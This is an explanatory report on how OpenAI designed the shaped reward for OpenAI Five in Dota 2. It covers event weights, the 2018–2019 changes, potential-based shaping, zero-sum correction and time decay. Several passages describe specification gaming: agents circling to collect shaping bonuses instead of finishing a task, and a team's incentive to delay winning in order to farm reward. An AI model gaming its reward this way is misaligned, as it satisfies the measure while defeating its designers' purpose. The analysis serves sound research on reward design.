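# The shaped reward, the game restrictions and the human exploits behind OpenAI Five

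## Dota 2 and OpenAI's project to play it

OpenAI Five was a set of neural networks that OpenAI, the San Francisco AI company, trained to play the video game Dota 2. On 13 April 2019 it became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport, winning two straight games against OG. It began with random parameters and learned by playing against copies of itself.

OpenAI rewarded OpenAI Five for more than winning. The team listed about twenty game events, gave each a weight, and corrected the resulting score in several ways. It also removed some heroes and items from the game and left certain decisions to hand-written scripts. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), a technical report that OpenAI first published in December 2019, gives the fullest account of this work.

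### The game

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Before the game, each player picks one hero to control, a character with its own abilities. There were 117 heroes to choose from in 2019. Each base contains a building called the Ancient, and a team loses when its Ancient is destroyed. Kills and money matter only insofar as they help a team destroy the other team's Ancient.

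Three paths called lanes connect the two bases. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes from both sides and attack any enemies they meet. Towers stand at intervals along each lane, and attackers have to destroy them in order, starting with the outermost. The barracks are behind the last towers in each lane. A team that loses a barracks faces stronger enemy creeps in that lane, and a team that loses all its barracks faces "mega creeps" in every lane and usually loses the game.

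Heroes start weak and grow stronger by gaining gold, which buys items, and experience, which raises their level and improves their abilities. The steadiest source of gold is the last hit, the killing blow on an enemy creep. Only the player who lands it gets the gold. A player can also kill a dying creep on their own side, which is called a deny, to keep the gold from the opponent. Killing an enemy hero also brings gold and experience, and takes that hero out of play until it returns to life.

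The courier is a unit that cannot fight but carries items from the shop to heroes in the field, so the heroes don't have to walk back for them. Roshan is a powerful neutral monster who stays in a fixed spot on the map. The team that kills him gains the Aegis, an item that revives its carrier once.

Fog hides the map from each team except near its own units and buildings. A player who joins teammates to attack a tower gives up the gold available from creeps in the meantime, hoping to control more of the map later. Players make such trades throughout the game, and the benefits sometimes take many minutes to appear.

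A typical Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes. The game engine runs at 30 frames per second, or roughly 80,000 frames per game, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, making about 20,000 decisions per hero per game. By comparison, Berner and colleagues estimate that a chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A policy is a function that turns what the agent has observed so far into probabilities for its next action. In OpenAI Five, the policy was a recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory from step to step) with about 159 million parameters. At every step it took in about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and picked one action from a set that averaged between 8,000 and 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. Five copies of the network, with identical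 parameters, each controlled one of the team's five heroes.

The other ingredient is the reward, a number that the training system computes during the game. The network also learns to estimate the reward to expect from a given position. Training makes an action more likely in similar positions if it leads to more reward than estimated, and less likely if it leads to less. OpenAI used an existing algorithm of this kind, Proximal Policy Optimization, and ran it on a very large scale.

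OpenAI Five trained through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the games get harder as the agent improves. In 80% of training games the latest version played itself, and in the other 20% it played an older version. OpenAI included older versions because an agent that plays only against its latest version can forget how to handle strategies that are no longer in use.

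A reward given only for winning or losing is called a sparse reward. It rewards exactly what the designers care about, but each game yields a single result for 20,000 decisions by each of five heroes. If the team wins, a well-judged teleport in the twelfth minute and a pointless death in the thirtieth receive the same reward. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. With a sparse reward, the only way to solve it is to average over a very large number of games, until the small contribution of a good action stands out from the noise.

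The delay before a game's result makes learning from it harder. Such agents maximise a discounted sum of future rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. Berner and colleagues convert γ into a horizon, roughly how far ahead future rewards still count, using H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the game time per step (0.133 seconds). In the June post that announced OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthens the horizon from about 67 seconds to a little over seven minutes. At the start of the game, a victory 20,000 steps away keeps about e^−40 of its value at the lower setting, which is effectively nothing, and about 1/400 at the higher one. Moving γ still closer to 1 gives the result more weight, but it also makes the reward credited to each action depend more on chance events in between.

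A shaped reward avoids much of this problem by rewarding intermediate events as well as the result. An agent that lands a last hit gets its reward almost at once, so few other actions could be mistaken for the cause. This helps most at the start of training. In the first games, according to OpenAI, the heroes walk aimlessly around the map, without following any plan that ends at the enemy Ancient.

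The drawback is that the agent now maximises something other than winning. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted a policy with the highest possible chance of beating professionals, but in practice maximised a reward function with extra signals. They call those signals important for successful training, though they were surprised by how far a small run without them got.

### The TrueSkill scale

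In self-play, an agent plays against itself and wins half its games whether it is weak or superhuman, so its training results are a poor measure of progress. OpenAI therefore rated its agents against a fixed pool of 83 reference agents using TrueSkill, a system that computes a skill rating from match results, much as Elo does in chess.

Berner and colleagues rate agents on a scale where random play scores 0. A bot that OpenAI wrote by hand, which could defeat beginners but not amateurs, scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions, OG, scores 254. An agent rated about 8.3 points above another wins roughly 80% of their games, and the version that beat OG is about eighteen such gaps above the hand-written bot.

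Equal gains in points need not take equal effort, and OpenAI's researchers suspect that the steep early rise in their curves partly reflects how easy it is to learn to beat bad opponents. The ratings also somewhat favor later agents, because every agent had to play on the final version of the game, which the early ones had never trained on. OpenAI's posts from 2017 and 2018 also quote TrueSkill figures for its earlier one-against-one bot, but those are on a different scale and aren't comparable with the 254.

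### From one hero to five

OpenAI began with Dota 2's 1v1 format, in which each side has a single hero and most of the teamwork disappears. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) dates the first reinforcement learning results to March 2017, in a toy version of the environment. By early June the bot was beating a tester from about the bottom 15% of players. On 11 August it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International, the game's annual world championship. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the post that announced the match, described the bot as self-taught, with no imitation of human play. That description fits the main training, but OpenAI also chose the item builds and trained one opening manoeuvre separately.

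The five-hero system followed in June 2018, when OpenAI announced that the system had started to beat amateur teams under a long list of restrictions. OpenAI dropped several of these over the summer and named wards (items that give vision of the map), Roshan and the fixed line-up of heroes as the most significant. On 5 August, the system played a public match, the Benchmark, against five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reported that the system won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. For the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad line-up of heroes for OpenAI Five. The system's estimated chance of winning was 2.9% before the start, and it lost.

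Less than three weeks later, OpenAI Five lost twice more, without any such handicap, at The International in Vancouver. It lost first to paiN Gaming, a professional team already eliminated from the tournament, and then to a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) maintains that the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) notes that the humans won despite severe restrictions on heroes and items.

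OpenAI (2019) attributed the turnaround between August and April mostly to eight times more training compute, which took the system from about 10,000 years of self-play to about 45,000. The version that played OG won 99.9% of its games against the August version, although the older one was playing on an unfamiliar edition of the game. The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) reported that OpenAI retired the system from competition after the 2–0 win. Before retiring it, OpenAI opened the system to the public from 18 to 21 April in an event called Arena. OpenAI Five won more than 99% of those games, but a few teams found ways to beat it.

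Training ran from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During that time Valve, the game's publisher, kept changing the rules, and one update arrived only eight days before the OG match. OpenAI also kept adding items, actions and inputs. The team handled these changes with what it called surgery, which meant editing a trained network so that it kept its skill and could continue training after the game or the network changed. To add a new input, the engineers connected it through weights of zero. The network then played exactly as before, and further training could change those weights if the input was useful. OpenAI performed more than twenty of these operations during training.

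This history makes OpenAI Five hard to study, since its final skill reflects every setting tried along the way. So in May 2019 OpenAI began training a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final environment and with a simpler schedule of settings. Training took about two months. (Berner and colleagues give the last day as both 12 June and 12 July, but only July fits that duration.) Rerun used about a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Many of the original run's detours were evidently unnecessary. But Rerun used the same shaped reward and scripts, so its success does not show that those were unnecessary.

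### Two ways to fail

OpenAI Five was a strong optimizer and won at Dota 2, as its makers wanted, although it trained on a reward that was only a stand-in for winning. The evidence is patchy on how much hand engineering it took to keep that reward in line with winning. Each full-scale run was so expensive, Berner and colleagues acknowledge, that the team settled many details, some of them large, for historical reasons or on preliminary tests, without a proper ablation (an experiment that removes or varies one component to measure its effect).

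A stand-in reward can lead to specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the term for behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally written but misses its purpose. In one of their examples, the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers gave the agent a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of racing. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to how the designers specified the task, since the learning algorithm worked correctly. They add that a better algorithm can make a small specification error matter more, because it may find a strange solution that a weaker one would miss. In Dota 2, the equivalent would be a team that could end the game but prolongs it to keep collecting reward from creeps and kills.

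An agent can also fail off-distribution, when it meets a situation unlike any in its training. A few days before the Dendi match, the professional Pajkatt beat the 1v1 bot in one game by buying a magic wand unusually early. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI fixed this by adding that item build to the training games, without changing the reward.

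Both failures can look like a strong agent doing something stupid, but they differ in the reward the agent collects. The circling boat scored very well on the measure it trained on, and a better reward function would have fixed its behavior. The 1v1 bot lost the fight and the game, doing badly even by its own reward, and it needed more varied opponents in training.

The line between specification gaming and failure in unfamiliar situations is not always clear. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so in their broad sense a set of training games without early wands is a specification error too. But the bot gained nothing by its mistake, so it wasn't gaming the specification. The distinction matters for interpreting the human victories over OpenAI's systems, because OpenAI set up Arena to find out whether creative or unfamiliar play could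 reliably beat OpenAI Five, which tests for failure in unfamiliar situations and only indirectly for specification gaming.

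## The events OpenAI Five was rewarded for

OpenAI Five's reward was a weighted sum of 21 kinds of game event. When a hero gained gold or a tower fell, for example, the training system added a set amount to the reward of one hero or all five. Berner and colleagues chose events that Dota 2 players generally consider good or bad for a team. In its June 2018 announcement, OpenAI said the reward consisted mostly of measures that human players use to track how they are doing, such as net worth, kills, deaths and last hits.

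The table below gives the weights from the 2019 report. "One hero" means only the hero responsible gets the reward. "Team" means each of the five heroes gets the full amount, so a team reward of 2 adds 10 to the team's total. Mana is the energy heroes spend on abilities, and shrines are buildings that heal nearby heroes. T1 is the outermost tower in a lane, T2 and T3 stand further in, and the T4 towers guard the Ancient.

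| Group | Event | Weight | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Experience gained, per point | 0.002 | One hero |
| | Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | One hero |
| | Gold spent on items without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | One hero |
| | Change in health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 (on a curve) | One hero |
| | Change in mana, as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | One hero |
| Fighting | Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
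| | Dying | −1 | One hero |
| | Last hit | −0.16 | One hero |
| | Deny | 0.15 | One hero |
| | Death of the courier | −2 | Team |
| Buildings and objectives | Barracks | 6 | Team |
| | Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Team |
| | Change in the Ancient's health, as a fraction of the maximum | 5 | Team |
| | T3 tower | 4.5 | Team |
| | Unlocking mega creeps | 4 | Team |
| | T2 tower | 3 | Team |
| | T1 tower, T4 tower or shrine (each) | 2.25 | Team |
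| Winning | Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Exploration | Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | One hero |

Only the ratios between these numbers matter much, because the training code rescaled rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. The numbers are also raw amounts. Before training on them, OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward, shrank every reward except the win bonus as the game went on, and shared part of each hero's reward with its teammates.

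### Gold, experience, health and mana

A hero who earns 1,000 gold gets a reward of 6, which is more than the 5 for winning the game. The hero keeps this reward after spending or losing the gold. Otherwise every purchase would have reduced its reward, including purchases of the items that make a hero strong enough to win. The hero also gets a bonus for spending gold on items without the courier's help, at a tenth of the rate for earning it, but Berner and colleagues don't explain why.

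Health has the most elaborate rule. OpenAI scored a hero at fraction x of full health as

(x + 1 − (1 − x)^4) / 2

and multiplied any change in the score by 2. The score is 1 at full health and 0 at death, but it doesn't fall in a straight line. At half health it is (0.5 + 1 − 0.0625) / 2, or about 0.72. Falling from full health to half therefore costs the hero 2 × (1 − 0.72), about 0.56, and falling from half to zero costs about 1.44. The difference is larger still at the extremes: the first tenth of a hero's health is worth 0.10 and the last tenth 0.44.

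This fits how the game works, since a hero on half health can still fight but one on a tenth may die to the next spell. A straight line would have penalized both losses equally. The curve penalizes the agent during the seconds before a death, while it can still react, whereas the flat penalty of 1 for dying comes only after the hero is dead. Because the reward follows changes in health, a hero that heals regains the reward it lost, so it can't gain reward by repeatedly getting hurt and healing.

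Mana is rewarded the same way, but linearly. Emptying a full mana bar lowers the reward by 0.75, which is regained as the mana returns. Casting a spell therefore brings a small immediate penalty, so the spell has to achieve something to be worth casting.

Neither penalty made the final agent timid. Berner and colleagues observed that human players are often cautious on low health, while OpenAI Five seemed to judge precisely when a weakened hero should risk an attack. It also used resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than humans, who tend to save them for a better moment.

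### Kills, deaths and last hits

The table lists a reward of −0.6 for killing an enemy hero, though OpenAI was not trying to discourage kills. A kill already brings in gold and experience, and Berner and colleagues considered the reward for those so high that they used a negative weight to reduce the total.

Suppose a kill gives a hero 250 gold and 300 experience (round numbers chosen for illustration). The gold is worth 250 × 0.006 = 1.5 and the experience 300 × 0.002 = 0.6, for a total of 2.1. The deduction of 0.6 for the kill reduces this to 1.5, before any of the later corrections. A kill would only reduce the killer's reward if it brought in very little, such as less than 100 gold and no experience. Subtracting the enemy's rewards then makes a kill more attractive, since the victim loses reward at the same moment.

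Last hits have a negative weight, −0.16, for the same reason. Berner and colleagues put the total reward for a last hit at about 0.4, which implies that the gold and experience are worth about 0.56. A deny gives the player no gold, so it has a positive weight.

A hero killed from full health immediately lost 3 in reward, 2 for the health and 1 for the death. When the courier died, every hero on the team lost 2. By the end of training the heroes shared all their rewards equally, so the penalty for one hero's death took 0.2 from each of the five, a tenth of what each lost when the courier died. A script controlled the courier, so the policy could not steer its own courier out of danger. It could still gain reward by hunting the enemy's courier, because the enemy's loss counted as a gain.

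Reducing the reward for kills did not stop the agent from looking for fights. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five at first preferred large group fights to building up resources, and it fell far behind if the enemy avoided fighting early. Later it learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was losing. They think the shaped reward probably influenced its style of play, but they don't attribute its early preference for fights to any particular reward weight.

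### Buildings, the Aegis and the win

Two-thirds of the reward for a building comes gradually as it loses health, and the other third comes when it is destroyed. A T1 tower is worth 1.5 for the damage and 0.75 for its destruction. A team that gets a tower to half health and then has to retreat still learns that the attack was useful, but has a reason to come back and destroy it.

Towers are worth much more than kills. If the heroes share rewards equally, the kill in the example above gives each of them 0.3, while a T1 tower gives each 2.25, seven or eight times as much. The weights rise toward the enemy base, from 2.25 for a T1 tower to 4.5 for a T3 and 6 for a barracks, but drop back to 2.25 for the T4 towers, which are closest to the Ancient.

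These weights weaken an argument OpenAI made in June 2018 that the system was optimizing over a long horizon. The commentator Blitz had estimated that the system's last-hitting was about as good as the median player's, but its choice of objectives matched a common professional strategy. It gave up gold from creeps so that its heroes could group up and attack towers. OpenAI said this reinforced its belief in the system's long-term planning, since the benefits of controlling the map come much later. But the heroes received reward for a tower while they were still damaging it, so a system that looked only a minute or so ahead could have learned the same strategy.

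Destroying the Ancient from full health brings each hero a reward of 10, with 5 for the damage and 5 for the win. Destroying the last enemy barracks also brings 10, with 6 for the building and 4 for unlocking mega creeps. Destroying the three outer towers of a single lane brings 9.75. Taking the Aegis brings 5, as much as the win bonus. A hero who collects 10,000 gold over the course of a game gets 60.

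Before the corrections, the win bonus is a small part of the reward a hero can collect. The corrections greatly increase its relative weight, because it is the only reward that keeps its full value late in the game, and the enemy's income cancels much of the reward for gold when the teams are level.

### What the list leaves out

A list of what players generally value will miss things they value but don't count, and things that matter only in context. In June 2018 OpenAI mentioned assists (helping a teammate to a kill) among the statistics behind the reward, but assists have no weight of their own in the 2019 table. A hero that assists is rewarded only through the gold and experience the game gives, or through its share of the team's reward.

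Wards are also missing from the list of rewarded events. In a Reddit question-and-answer thread that nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, opened in April 2019, a colleague said the agent had learned some things much worse than expected, including warding and the choice between the two barracks in each lane. One barracks strengthens melee creeps and the other ranged creeps, but the heroes got the same reward of 6 for destroying either. The team thought the agent should destroy the melee barracks first, though the colleague allowed for a small chance that the humans were wrong.

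The thread contains some evidence that OpenAI Five was not necessarily bad at things its designers did not reward. The same colleague was fairly sure that warding had been much better at the Benchmark match in August 2018, though wards had no weight in that year's table either. He also warned that in such a complex project, it was hard to tell a difficult skill from a bug or a mistake in the training design. He gave moving heroes around the map early in the game as an example of a skill that was easier to learn than expected. The team had thought it would be very hard because it means giving up reward at first, but it turned out to be fairly easy.

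The list of rewarded events may also have steered the agent toward conventional play. When a user asked about rewarding only wins and losses, nadipity replied that this could let the AI find ways to win that don't follow the typical path of a Dota game.

### How the weights changed between 2018 and 2019

OpenAI published an earlier version of the reward in 2018, when the five-hero system was new. Most of it is identical to the 2019 version, including the weights for experience, gold, health, mana, kills and deaths, and the bonus for mega creeps.

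The 2018 and 2019 rewards for towers, shrines and barracks are the same, though they are written differently. In 2018 a standing building was worth its weight times (1 + 2h), where h is the fraction of its health remaining. The T1 tower had a weight of 0.75, so at full health it was worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. It lost 1.5 of this as it took damage and the other 0.75 when it fell, which is the 2019 rule. The same calculation gives the 2019 figures for every other tower, the shrines and the barracks.

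The total reward for winning is also the same in both versions, at 10, although OpenAI divided it differently. In 2018 the Ancient was worth 2.5 for standing and 5 for its health, and winning added a bonus of 2.5. The 2019 table lists 5 for the Ancient's health and 5 for the win. In both versions, half of the total comes at the moment of victory.

That leaves a short list of real differences:

| Event | 2018 | 2019 |
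|---|---|---|
| Last hit | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Deny | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.02 | −0.15 per second |
| Gold spent without the courier | No entry | 0.0006 per unit |
| Death of the courier | No entry | −2 |
| Gaining the Aegis | No entry | 5 |

Two of the new entries, for gaining the Aegis and losing a courier, fit changes in the game OpenAI Five was playing. Roshan, who drops the Aegis, was still off limits in June 2018. In August 2018 OpenAI also switched from several couriers per team to the usual one, which made losing a courier more serious.

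The last-hit weight changed from a bonus on top of the gold and experience in 2018 to a deduction of the same size in 2019. If the gold and experience from a last hit are worth about 0.56, the total reward fell from about 0.72 to 0.4, a large change for one of the most common events in the game. Berner and colleagues explain why they wanted a negative weight but don't mention that it used to be positive.

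### The 1v1 bot's reward

Much less is known about the reward behind the 1v1 bot that beat Dendi in 2017. The day after the match, Irpan (2017) assumed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that the bot did not learn from wins alone. A few days later, OpenAI confirmed that the bot was rewarded for winning and for basic metrics like health and last hits, but would not yet discuss the agent's internals. The June 2018 post added kills to the list. None of these accounts gives the weights.

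The bot had a separate reward for creep blocking, an opening trick in which a player walks in front of their own creeps to slow them down. Since this happens before the opponent appears, OpenAI could train it separately, without self-play, and then combine it with the rest of the bot. The extra reward may not have been necessary, as a later model for two-against-two games learned creep blocking without it.

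### Hand-designed or hand-tuned

The OpenAI team designed this reward using its members' knowledge of Dota 2. It is less clear whether they also tuned it by repeatedly training an agent, looking at the results and adjusting the weights. Berner and colleagues report that the team built the reward function once, at the start of the project, and made only minor tweaks when the game version changed. The team found that its first choice of what to reward worked fairly well, and it never changed the health curve. OpenAI gave a similar account in 2018, writing that Dota experts on the team had chosen the signals and weights at the start and had changed them only a handful of times since.

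The two tables support this account for the period between them. Most of the weights stayed the same through ten months of training, during which OpenAI changed the network, the game version and many of the training settings. Even the negative kill weight could have been chosen without training an agent first, because adding up the gold and experience from a kill shows that the total was high.

The record of changes to the reward is incomplete, though. Berner and colleagues left minor changes, such as improvements to the reward weights, out of their list of surgeries. They also say they changed the reward structure as they experimented and learned. Two snapshots can't show weights that OpenAI changed and later changed back. The claim that the team set the weights at the start is also impossible to check for the 1v1 period, when the team could have learned from months of training which rewards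 worked.

Whether the reward was hand-tuned also depends on what counts as part of it. OpenAI added the lane penalty after noticing that its agents tended to stay together in one lane, and it increased reward sharing between teammates in stages during training. Those parts were closer to tuning. The list of events and their weights is more fairly described as "hand-designed and lightly adjusted" than as "hand-tuned".

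Researchers working on *Honor of Kings*, another multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game, have used very similar rewards. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a weight of −0.5 for a kill and −1 for a death, although its last-hit weight is +0.5. In *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022), a training environment for the game, the weights for gold, health, mana, kills and deaths are identical to OpenAI's. *Hokoff* (2024), a dataset and benchmark built on the game, also uses a weighted list of events. Five identical weights are unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least some were probably borrowed. If weights chosen for Dota 2 also work in a different game, their exact values may not matter much.

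This is only indirect evidence, and OpenAI's own experiments don't settle the question. Berner and colleagues tested training without the lane penalty and, separately, without any of the intermediate rewards, but they report no experiment that varied the weight of a kill, a tower or a last hit on its own. The team's first guess was good enough to beat the world champions, but it is unknown how much worse it could have been and still worked.

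## How the extra rewards were tied to winning

Before any corrections, OpenAI Five could collect far more reward from gold than from winning. It might have learned to keep collecting gold instead of destroying the enemy Ancient to win.

Researchers had encountered this problem long before Dota 2. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the standard example, a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for progress along the way. The agent rode in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly, and did not reach the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a case closer to Dota 2, in which a soccer robot gets extra reward for reaching the ball and can accumulate more reward from touching it than from scoring.

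Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, produced the failure deliberately. They used PPO, the same algorithm OpenAI used, to train agents to cross a small grid, and gave a bonus for every step toward the goal but no penalty for steps away from it. By their calculation, an agent moving back and forth between two neighboring squares would collect about 2.0 in discounted reward, comparable to what it would get for reaching the goal. No agent learned the task in their 20 runs with this bonus.

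Dota 2 has rewards that can encourage the same behavior. A team can destroy each tower only once, but new creeps keep arriving for as long as the game lasts, and each one is worth gold. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly says that repeated bonuses are more dangerous than one-time bonuses because they can make prolonging an episode more attractive, though a one-time bonus can still change which strategy an agent prefers.

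### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state of the game a score for how promising it is. When play moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a better state brings a reward, and moving back costs about as much. Going in circles therefore earns almost nothing.

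The proof rests on a cancellation. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the matching term in the second, and the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with the matching term in the third, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over n steps, this telescoping sum equals γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), whatever the states in between.

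The designer must also set the potential to zero in every state where the game is over. The first term then disappears, and the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting position. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies, including which one is best, stays the same. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the mechanism as adding a potential at one transition and subtracting it at the next.

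If a potential gave a team 2.25 for destroying a T1 tower, each hero would get about 2.25 when the tower fell, lose a small amount at every step afterwards, and lose the 2.25 at the end of the game. The discounted total would be exactly zero. The agent would learn at once that destroying the tower was promising, but it would gain nothing from the tower unless the tower helped it win.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Other rewards may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer needs a separate argument or an experiment to show it.

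The guarantee doesn't cover how fast an agent learns or what it does while learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two potentials on a grid where agents had to find the single gap in a line of lava. A potential based on the walking distance around obstacles sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. Both were of the form that Ng and his co-authors had proved safe, so choosing a useful one still required knowledge of the task.

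### Why the guarantee does not cover OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues write that they modeled their reward "loosely after potential-based shaping functions" and that the guarantees of those functions do not apply. They don't explain how their reward differs from them, but the published rules are detailed enough to work it out. The derivation below is this report's analysis of those rules; OpenAI did not publish it.

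The reward for gold departs most clearly from potential-based shaping. Suppose a hero earns 500 gold, which is worth 3 in reward, then spends it on healing items and uses them up. The hero is roughly where it started, but it keeps the 3 and can earn another 3 by repeating this. Under a potential based on the gold a hero holds, it would have lost the first 3 when it bought the items.

A potential could instead count all the gold a hero has ever earned, which never falls. But it would have to return to zero when the game ended, deducting all the reward the hero had received for gold. OpenAI's rules contain no such deduction for gold, experience, kills, last hits or denies. A team that wins after a long and profitable game therefore gets more reward than a team that wins quickly, whereas true potential-based shaping would add nothing to either total.

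The rewards for health, mana and damage to buildings are closer to the theory, because they follow quantities that describe the current state. In its 2018 description of the reward, OpenAI gave the agent the increase in its score from one moment to the next. This is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ. It splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is the potential-based reward, which cannot change the best policy. The remainder, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), is an extra reward at every step, proportional to the team's lead. (Khabibullaev and Dandekar make the same split in reverse, as plain progress plus a per-step term.) These extra rewards add up to more if the team gets ahead sooner, so the agent has a reason to take an early lead even if a later one would serve it equally well.

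The size of the distortion depends on the horizon H, because (1 − γ)Φ per step equals Φ/H per second of game time. Suppose a team destroys a tower worth 2.25 and loses one of equal value two minutes later. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the later loss counts for 51% as much as the gain, so the team gains about 1.1 from an even trade. With a horizon of 840 seconds, it gains 0.3. Under the potential-based formula, the trade would have been worth nothing at either horizon.

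These differences don't mean that OpenAI Five would have learned faster or slower with a strictly potential-based reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two approaches on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to the scale of the weights. For a team choosing weights by hand, the lower sensitivity would have been more useful than the small speedup.

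OpenAI came across one case in which an agent's win rate rose while its shaped reward stayed about the same. While debugging a failed surgery, a team member replaced 128 learned parameters, left over from an abandoned feature, with zeros. The altered agent beat the original in about 55% of games. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this small improvement because the reward barely changed.

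### Subtracting the enemy's reward

In self-play, both teams can raise their reward by not attacking each other, because all ten heroes can then kill creeps safely and collect gold. This can happen without any agreement if each side does better by farming than by starting a fight. Since the same network controls both sides, if it learns to avoid fights, both teams do so at once. In its June 2018 announcement, OpenAI called such outcomes "positive-sum situations" and said it had adjusted the reward to prevent them.

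The adjustment subtracts the enemy team's average reward from the reward of each hero. If hero i earns rᵢ and the five enemies earn e₁ to e₅, then

corrected rᵢ = rᵢ − (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅) / 5.

The ten corrected rewards always add up to zero. The table applies the formula to three invented minutes of play, counting only the reward for gold.

| What happens in one minute | Reward per hero before correction (Team A / Team B) | Reward per hero after correction (Team A / Team B) |
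|---|---|---|
| Both teams farm in peace and every hero earns 400 gold | 2.4 / 2.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Both teams harass each other and every hero earns 100 gold | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Team A earns 400 gold per hero and holds Team B to 250 | 2.4 / 1.5 | +0.9 / −0.9 |

Peaceful farming brings four times as much reward as mutual harassment before the correction. Afterwards, both bring no reward, and a team can gain only by doing better than its opponent.

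The correction also rewards defense. OpenAI's list contains no penalty for losing a tower, but when a T3 tower falls, each attacker gains 4.5 and the correction subtracts 4.5 from each defender. A team that saves the tower avoids that loss. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 description that for every event it rewarded, the agent automatically received a comparable signal for preventing the enemy from achieving it.

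A hero's reward now depends on events it had no part in, which makes it harder to work out which actions deserve the credit. When an enemy hero dies from full health, for example, its reward falls by 3. That lowers the enemy team's average by 0.6, so every hero on the other team gains 0.6, even one at the far end of the map.

Even with zero-sum rewards, the agent maximizes its margin over the enemy rather than its chance of winning, much as a soccer team might if the league table counted only goal difference. Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive for equal teams to keep a truce, but a team that controls most of the map out-earns its opponent every minute, so it can still have a reason to delay the end of the game.

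### Shrinking the rewards over time

OpenAI's other adjustment multiplied rewards by a factor that shrinks as the game goes on:

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor takes away 40% of a reward's value every ten minutes. In the 2019 version it applied to everything except the reward for winning or losing.

| Minute | Factor | 1,000 gold | T3 tower | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
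| 0 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.216 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 5 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 5 |

The stated purpose was to balance learning between the early and late game. Heroes become far stronger over time. Berner and colleagues give the example of a character that struggles to kill one creep early on but later kills many with a single stroke. The late game therefore produces much more reward, both positive and negative. Without a correction, training would have focused on it and neglected the opening. OpenAI added in its 2018 description that a team that plays the opening badly may find it hard to recover.

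The factor also made winning more important relative to everything else as the game went on, an effect OpenAI doesn't discuss. A T3 tower is worth 90% as much as the win bonus at the start of the game and 12% as much at minute 40.

A rough calculation shows how time weighting affects the incentive to delay a win. Suppose a team could destroy the Ancient now, but by waiting a minute it would out-earn the enemy by 300 gold per hero. Without time weighting, that lead is worth 1.8 and finishing the game is worth 10 (5 for the Ancient's health and 5 for the win). With a horizon of 840 seconds, a minute's delay reduces the 10 by about 7%, or 0.7, so the team should wait. With time weighting, at minute 30, the extra gold is worth only 0.39 and the delay loses about 0.47, mostly from the win bonus, so the team should finish. At minute 20, waiting would still be better by about 0.1.

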